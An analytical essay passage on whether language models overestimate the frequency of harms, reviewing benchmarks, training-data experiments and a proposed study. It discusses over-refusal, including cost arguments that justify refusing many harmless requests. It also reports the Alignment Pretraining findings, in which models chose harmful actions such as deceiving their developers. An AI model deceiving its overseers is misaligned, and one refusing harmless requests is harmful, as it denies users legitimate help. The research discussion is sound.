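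That experiment changed only the language of the prompt and kept the nine earlier rounds identical. The paper's full title includes the advice to try asking in Japanese. If language alone changes the recommendation, the choice can't come from a single stable estimate of how dangerous the situation is. The change could still come from the training data, because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may differ greatly from English writing. But a model could learn a moral aversion to nuclear weapons from that difference without changing its estimate of how likely an attack is.

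Crises are also a poor test of a model's general sense of how common conflict is, because the prompt already describes a crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such tests to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Excessive aggression in arms control talks would be harder to attribute to the setting. In a better test, researchers could describe real past disputes without names or dates and ask models how each one ended. Historians know how many of those disputes led to war, so the answers would show whether models predict war too often.

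### Concern about risk

Questionnaires about risk come closer to measuring a sense of danger, but their results are mixed. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a range of now-old models a standard questionnaire about risks in five areas of life, including money, health and recreation. It asks how risky various activities are and how likely the respondent is to do them. The models rated health and moral risks as far more serious than people do, but they were often less cautious than people on questions about taking risks.

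A model that overestimated danger and acted on its estimate should have been more cautious in both parts. One reason for the mismatch may be that a language model has no body or spouse, so its answer about what it would do is a kind of role-play. The ratings are also an imperfect measure of how likely the model thinks harm is, because "risky" combines how likely a bad outcome is with how bad it would be, and for moral questions it may just mean "wrong". Someone could rate keeping a lost wallet as very risky even if they didn't expect the owner to find out.

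The same benchmark used material from the 1978 study of causes of death to test for errors of judgment that arise when dramatic examples come easily to mind. The stronger models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, were less prone than people to most of the errors in that part, and Zhou and colleagues don't list this one among the exceptions. So models whose ratings of health risks seemed much too high did fairly well on a question about frequency. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the test in training, but the contrast is a reason not to treat high ratings of risk as high estimates of frequency.

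### Refusals and the cost of being wrong

A model's refusal can depend on the form of a request as much as on its danger. If someone asks how to kill a frozen computer program and gets a warning about violence, they could reasonably suspect that the model sees danger everywhere, but the refusal alone doesn't show this. Before the oranium game, several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, wouldn't answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models played when the same decision was a move in that academic game.

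Even a model that weighs every request carefully should refuse many harmless ones. Let a helpful answer be worth 1, let a harmful outcome cost *C*, and let *p* be the probability of harm. If a refusal is worth 0, the expected value of answering is

(1 − *p*) − *Cp*

which is positive only when *p* is below 1/(1 + *C*). If the harm costs 99 times what a helpful answer is worth, refusing is right whenever its probability exceeds 1%. At a probability of 2%, a perfectly informed model would refuse, and 98 of every 100 people it turned away would have had harmless reasons for asking.

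A refusal therefore depends on two numbers, and an observer sees neither of them.

| Estimated probability of harm | Cost of harm | Refuse above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99 | 1% | Answer |
| 0.5% | 999 | 0.1% | Refuse |
| 5% | 99 | 1% | Refuse |
| 5% | 9 | 10% | Answer |

If the true probability is 0.5%, the model in the second row has an accurate estimate and refuses, while the one in the last row answers although its estimate is ten times too high. Developers have good reason to treat a dangerous answer as much worse than an unnecessary refusal, because a dangerous answer can hurt someone and attract bad publicity, while an unnecessary refusal usually just annoys one user. A model that learned this preference from human raters could become more cautious without changing its estimates of how common harm is.

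The same reasoning applies to the simulated crises. If an attack on an unprepared country would do it 50 times as much harm as arming would, arming is worthwhile whenever it would prevent the attack and the chance of attack is above 2%. So a model that starts an arms race may still assign war a very low probability.

A researcher could try to separate a model's estimate of how common harm is from the weight it gives to that harm by stating the probability in the prompt. The prompt might say that one in 1,000 people who make a request cause serious harm, then one in 500, and so on, with the harm itself held constant. Suppose the model starts to refuse at 2%. This implies that it gives 49 times as much weight to avoiding helping someone who would cause harm as to helping someone who wouldn't. The researcher would then repeat the request without the probability. If the model still refused, its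 own estimate would seem to be above 2%, and if the true figure were 0.1%, that would be evidence of a large overestimate.

The method assumes that the model treats a probability stated in the prompt as it would its own estimate, which may not be true. GPT-4o-mini's safety ratings of Los Angeles neighbourhoods stayed biased even when Nguyen and Lin supplied crime rankings. A model that reacts to the word "kill" may also refuse at any probability. If it refuses even when the prompt gives the chance of harm as one in a billion, it is following a rule, and researchers cannot infer an estimate from the refusal.

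Prices are easier to interpret than other decisions because the question can state the stakes. Suppose an insurance policy pays $100,000 if an average American dies by homicide within a year. At the 2024 rate of 6.2 per 100,000, the fair price before expenses is $6.20, and a model that charged $62 would be acting as if homicide were ten times as common as it is. A researcher could then ask the model to price the same policy for a disease that kills equally often. Because the payout is the same, a higher price for homicide would suggest that the model treats homicide as more common. A model that recalls both official rates could calculate the prices from them, so the policies should cover groups of people for whom nobody has published the rates.

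## Experiments that change what a model reads

If a model overestimates how common murder is, the cause could be news coverage, exaggerated guesses in the corpus or cautious post-training, and an audit can't separate these causes. An experimenter can isolate the effect of news coverage by training two copies of a model on text that differs only in the number of murder stories.

Even a very strong correlation can't replace an experiment that changes what a model reads. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an OLMo model on 1,197 simple facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the training documents that mentioned both parts of it, such as France and Paris. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the model's chance of recalling the fact was .93. But facts that appear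 in more documents also tend to concern better-known places and people, and probably appear in clearer sentences. The study measured whether answers were right, and frequent mention can reduce error as well as cause it. For example, a model may recall the homicide rate correctly because many documents repeat it.

Few researchers can afford to pretrain a model, so most take a finished one and train it further on a small new collection of text. The model processes this text last and all together, whereas in pretraining the same text would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. Later text probably has more influence, because further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. Many experimenters also adjust only a small part of the model. These experiments can show that text can shift a model's answers, but the size of the shift doesn't reliably indicate how much the same text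 would shift them in pretraining.

### Adding up single coin flips

A single murder report doesn't show how common murder is, so a model has to combine many reports to learn the frequency from them. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this ability with coin flips. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, on 6,000 short pieces of computer code, each of which gave the result of one flip. The four coins had meaningless names such as KLS. Two were fair, one favoured heads and one favoured tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the training runs and 80% in the other half, but no piece of code stated a probability.

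The researchers then asked each model whether a biased coin's probability was 0.7 or 0.8. Every model rated 0.8 as more likely, including those trained only on 70% coins. But the models trained on 80% coins did so by a wider margin, and this difference was enough to identify the training data of 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips, so the models had evidently combined many separate examples.

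They were much worse at stating the frequency. When the researchers asked for a coin's probability without giving options, the answers were only somewhat better than answers about the wrong coin. GPT-3.5 could often identify which side a coin favoured but couldn't distinguish a biased coin from a fair one. GPT-4 could do both.

The models also exaggerated the bias when they predicted flips. On average, they gave the favoured side of a 70% coin a probability of about 82%, and the favoured side of an 80% coin about 97%. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that earlier post-training may have made the models favour likely answers too strongly, or that OpenAI's training service did something they couldn't see. This error is the opposite of compression. A model that gives the favoured side of an 80% coin a probability of 97% gives the other side 3% instead of 20%. If it made the same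 error about harm, it would underestimate harms that make up a small share of its text.

The coin task is also easier than learning from news because its training data recorded tails as faithfully as heads. It therefore shows that models can add up instances, but not that they can allow for missing ones. News is more like a record of a fair coin from which someone has deleted nine in ten tails. Heads would make up 91% of that record, and a model would have to know about the deletions to arrive at 50%. A researcher could test this by deleting tails from the training sets and adding documents to half of the sets to explain the deletions.

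### Varying how often a fact appears

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) increased exposure in steps. They invented 50 pairs of people and wrote 40 training sentences about each person. At the lowest level, two sentences linked the person to one institution and two to another. At the highest level, 28 sentences linked one member of the pair to the first institution and the other member to the second. The remaining sentences stated a neutral fact, so each person had the same amount of text.

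After training, the models received biographies of both people and a question that only one of them fitted. The question also named an institution that appeared in both biographies, so the institution shouldn't have affected the answer. Tong and colleagues measured how much more a model leaned toward the wrong person when the question named the institution that training had linked to that person than when it named the other institution. They ran the experiment three times on each of three models, all with about 3 billion parameters.

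| Model | Lean at lowest dose | Lean at highest dose | Increase per full dose in the three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | .028 | .232 | .159 to .338 |
| Llama 3.2 | .002 | .064 | .020 to .099 |
| Ministral 3 | .013 | .564 | .359 to .618 |

The lean toward the wrong person, measured as a difference in log probability per token, rose with exposure in all nine runs, although not at every step. When the question named the linked institution, the highest dose made the wrong name about 1.8 times as probable per token, relative to the right one, for Ministral, but only about 7% more probable for Llama. The average slope was ten times as steep for Ministral as for Llama, even though the training sentences followed the same design and the models were similar in size. So even with an exact count of the murder stories in a corpus, we couldn't predict how much they distort a particular model's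 estimates.

The experiment is good evidence that repetition can influence an answer even when the prompt contains all the information the model needs. But Tong and colleagues adjusted only the last four layers of each model, and they measured an association between a person and an institution. A model can strongly associate a city with murder without overestimating how many murders happen there.

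### Training on particular news sources

Two studies used real news instead of invented sentences. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) trained copies of BERT, an early language model, each on a week of coronavirus coverage from one outlet (CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR). They gave each copy sentences with a missing word, such as one about whether closing most businesses was "necessary" or "unnecessary", and compared its scores for the possible answers with Pew survey responses from people who relied mainly on that outlet.

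The scores correlated at .458 with the shares of people who chose each answer, compared with .274 for BERT without the extra training. The correlation was only .190 without adding up the probabilities of synonyms such as "necessary" and "required".

This experiment closely resembles the cultivation surveys, with a different copy of the model in place of each audience. The extra text clearly changed the models, since the researchers chose what each copy was trained on. But the experiment doesn't show that the news changed people's opinions. Fox News viewers may have chosen the channel because they already agreed with it, and a model trained on its coverage would predict their answers either way. The survey questions were also about opinions, such as whether a policy was needed, not how common anything was.

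Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced Chinese state-controlled news from training corpora to chatbots. They collected 530,694 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and 198,872 articles from an app that promotes approved content. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would remove little of this text.

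Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training copies of Llama 2, each on up to 64,000 documents of a single kind: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They gave every copy the same English post-training and asked it 144 questions about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's answer. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was more favourable almost 80% of the time.

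The comparison texts are the best part of this design. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese text. The scripted articles had the largest effect, even compared with news on similar topics, which is the evidence that their content mattered. An experiment on harm needs a similar control. If researchers added crime stories and compared the model only with its original version, they couldn't tell the effect of the crime content from the effect of training on more news.

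The 80% figure measures how often the new answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a tiny improvement in every answer would score 100%. But some changes were large. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic country.

Waight and colleagues then audited commercial chatbots. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time when the question was about China, and 52.8% of the time when it wasn't. When a language model judged the answers instead, the figures for questions about China ranged from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. Across 37 other countries, answers in the national language tended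 to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers in Good Authority, reports that the pattern held when they repeated the audit with newer models, including GPT-5.5.

These audits are correlational. Chinese text written without official involvement may also be more favorable to China than English text is, and the researchers could not test this by retraining a commercial model without state media. They base their conclusion on all six studies together.

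Favourability is closer to an attitude than to an estimate of frequency, so a model might praise a government and still give the correct number of executions. State media could also distort frequencies in the opposite direction to crime news, making harm seem rarer by leaving out riots and accidents. Waight and colleagues could have tested this by asking their retrained models how many people die in Chinese coal mines each year, but they asked about leaders, institutions and the political system.

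### Uneven samples in a prompt

A model's prompt can also contain skewed text, for example when the model summarises search results. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt containing 39 statements about the behaviour of two animal communities. The statements described 18 good and 8 bad actions for the larger community, and 9 good and 4 bad for the smaller one, so the proportions were identical. When asked to choose a teammate from one of the communities, people chose the smaller community 46% of the time, while nine language models chose it 15% of the time on average. In a similar task about investing in one of two companies, people chose the less-described company 40% of the time and models chose it 31% of the time.

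Extra mentions helped the larger community because most of them described good actions. If most of the actions had been crimes, a model that responded to the number of statements rather than the proportion might have judged the larger community more dangerous, but Mai and colleagues didn't test this.

The experiments also tested whether the number of statements was responsible. When both communities had 13 statements, four models chose the previously smaller community 37% to 52% of the time. When the larger community had a slightly lower share of good actions (16 of 24, against 9 of 13), the same models still chose the smaller one only 22% to 35% of the time. When the numbers of statements were equal, all four usually preferred the community with the higher share of good actions, so they could use proportions in that case.

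Mai and colleagues interpret the preference for the larger community as a false association, but compression could explain it without any error. Suppose a cautious judge starts by assuming that half of any community's actions are good and gives this assumption the weight of two statements. The judge then estimates that 67.9% (19 in 28) of the larger community's actions are good, compared with 66.7% (10 in 15) of the smaller one's. The estimate for the larger community is higher because there is more evidence that it is good. If the assumption had the weight of six statements, the judge would slightly prefer the larger community even in the version where its share of good actions was lower.

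Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the models what proportion of each community's actions were good. A model that gave the same correct proportion for both might prefer the safer choice, while one that gave a much higher proportion for the larger community would be mistaking volume for frequency.

### Pretraining with more or less text about harmful AI

Only one of these projects changed pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether stories about dangerous AI make a model behave more like the AI in them. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters each on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first had ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human characters, which took out about 9% of the documents. The other two had ordinary web text plus about 1% of artificial documents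 about AI systems in high-stakes situations, where the AI behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios in which an AI assistant could choose a safe action or a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers. Some scenarios matched the artificial documents, while others came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of harmful choices before post-training.

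| Text about AI | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of harmful AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that pretraining text can affect a model's behavior, although Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind and so couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Adding more stories about dangerous AI raised harmful choices by only six percentage points in scenarios that matched the stories, and not at all in the others. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already contains so many of these stories that more add little. If murder stories work the same way, doubling their number in a web corpus might hardly change a model, and an experimenter would learn more by removing them.

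Adding stories of well-behaved AI worked much better than removing stories of harmful AI. The equivalent for crime would be adding accounts of uneventful evenings to the corpus rather than removing accounts of murders. But the added stories also explained why the AI rejected the harmful option, so the model learned more from them than how often AI behaves well.

The study doesn't test whether the model estimates frequencies accurately, because there is no true rate at which AI assistants deceive their developers in such scenarios. The 45% share therefore can't be judged too high or too low. It could reflect the model's prediction of how an AI character usually acts, which would be a kind of implicit estimate, or simply which answer sounded more familiar.

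### Whether post-training removes the shift

Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training. When the prompt then told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary text made harmful choices 34% of the time, and the one with extra stories of well-behaved AI did so 9% of the time, so that difference from pretraining survived. But post-training reversed the effect of extra stories of harmful AI, and the model with those stories ended up making fewer harmful choices than the one with ordinary text. They suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct in post-training when a model has learned it more distinctly.

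Before post-training, artificial documents had more effect when the researchers added them near the end of training than when they spread them throughout. Harmful stories added late also led to more harmful choices after post-training. Experiments with further training always put the new text last, so they may exaggerate how much of a shift would survive.

Studies of other biases disagree about how much post-training changes them. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared models that had different pretraining but the same examples of good replies, and models that had the same pretraining but different examples. The models' errors of judgment depended mainly on pretraining. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) found that one component, deep bias, stayed close to its pretrained level through later training. Total bias still grew, from 35.8% after training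 on examples of good replies to 51.5% after the last stage, because later training added new biases.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that pretrained models match people's behaviour in psychology experiments better than post-trained assistants do, and that the gap is wider in newer models. It suggests that training for correct reasoning may overwrite human heuristics the models had learned. If overestimating dramatic harms is one of those heuristics, post-training might reduce it. But *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of the same models on estimates of people's views, and found that the post-trained versions made larger errors and varied their answers much less. An assistant may therefore give the same wrong number every time, and that consistency can be mistaken for accuracy.

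The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reviews several studies in which post-training reduced explicit social bias but left implicit bias in place. A similar result for harm would be an assistant that gives the official homicide rate but prices insurance as if murder were more common. This is only an analogy, because those studies concern stereotypes about groups of people rather than frequencies.

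### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varied the number of stories about a harm and then asked the model how common the harm is. Researchers could do this with an invented country in which a million people die each year, 10,000 of them by murder and 10,000 of kidney disease. These facts would be the same in every version of the training text. Each version would include 100 stories about deaths from kidney disease and either 100, 400, 1,600 or 6,400 about murders. Unrelated stories in the same style would keep the length and the amount of news equal across versions.

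A model may already estimate that murder is rarer or more common than kidney disease because of what it learned about real countries. To control for this, the researchers would also make versions in which kidney disease got the extra stories. If the estimate rose for whichever cause had more stories, the number of stories would explain the rise. If it rose only for murder, something about murder itself would matter as well.

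Half of the versions would include official tables of deaths. A high estimate for murder would be an error from a model trained with the tables, but might be reasonable from one trained without them, since a reader who has seen 6,400 murder victims and 100 kidney patients can't know how many deaths went unreported. The tables would have to appear often enough for the model to learn them. In the study by Liu, Wang and colleagues, a cutoff of 108 documents best separated the facts the model recalled in English from those it missed, so a single copy of a table could easily have no effect. Two hundred documents that state the figures in different words would be a sensible start.

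The extra stories could describe new victims or the same 100. In real news, a single murder can produce hundreds of articles, and a model that distinguishes between victims should not treat these as hundreds of murders. Comparing 6,400 stories about different victims with 6,400 about the same 100 would show whether the model responds to the number of events or only to the amount of text.

Researchers can already train a model to absorb invented facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained models on 10,000 artificial documents for each false fact. The models then used the facts in rough estimates, even when it took several steps of reasoning to get from the fact to the estimate. But those documents presented the facts as true, so the models had less to infer. In the experiment on harm, only the tables should state a frequency. The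 stories could not include clues such as "the third killing this week", which a language model asked to write crime reports would probably add unless told not to.

After training, the researchers would ask the model for explicit estimates, such as the number of murders per 100,000 deaths. To get implicit estimates, they could have it fill in causes on a death register, price insurance against each cause, and say how many murder trials a town's court should plan for. The score would be ln(estimated murders/estimated kidney deaths), which should be zero because the true numbers are equal.

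If this score is plotted against the logarithm of the ratio of stories, the slope of the line should be approximately the weight on coverage in the earlier formula, after compression. A slope of zero would mean that coverage had no effect. With 64 times as many stories about murder as about kidney disease, a slope of 0.1 would make the estimate for murder about 1.5 times the one for kidney disease, and a slope of 0.5 would make it eight times as high. If the tables flattened the line for explicit estimates but not for insurance prices, the model would have learned the official figures but not used them when setting prices. If they flattened both, skewed news would be much less of a worry wherever good statistics exist.

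The four numbers of murder stories and the three swapped versions, each with and without tables, make 14 training sets, or 42 runs if the researchers repeat each one three times. Further training on an open model would take little compute. Pretraining takes much more, and each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. But compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens would take around 530 hours. All 42 runs together would then take only slightly more compute than one of theirs. Early small models amplified the skew in their text, so the researchers would also need a few larger runs to see whether the slope shrinks with size.

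The researchers should then give every model the same post-training and ask the same questions again. A slope that was steep before post-training and flat afterward would show that post-training had removed the effect of coverage. They should also ask about real countries before and after the training on stories. If training on stories about murders in an invented country raised a model's estimate for the United States, it would have done more than teach the model facts about one place. Similarly, a sad news report raised people's estimates of unrelated causes of death.

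An invented country gives good control but is unlike a real corpus, which mixes stories, tables, films and arguments about crime. A second experiment could train a model on an open corpus such as Dolma, with most of the crime stories removed but every page that gives crime statistics kept. A comparison model would be trained on the same corpus with an equal amount of sport or business news removed instead. If the first model gave lower estimates of violence, in numbers or in prices, and the comparison model did not, real crime news would be responsible for at least part of the estimate.
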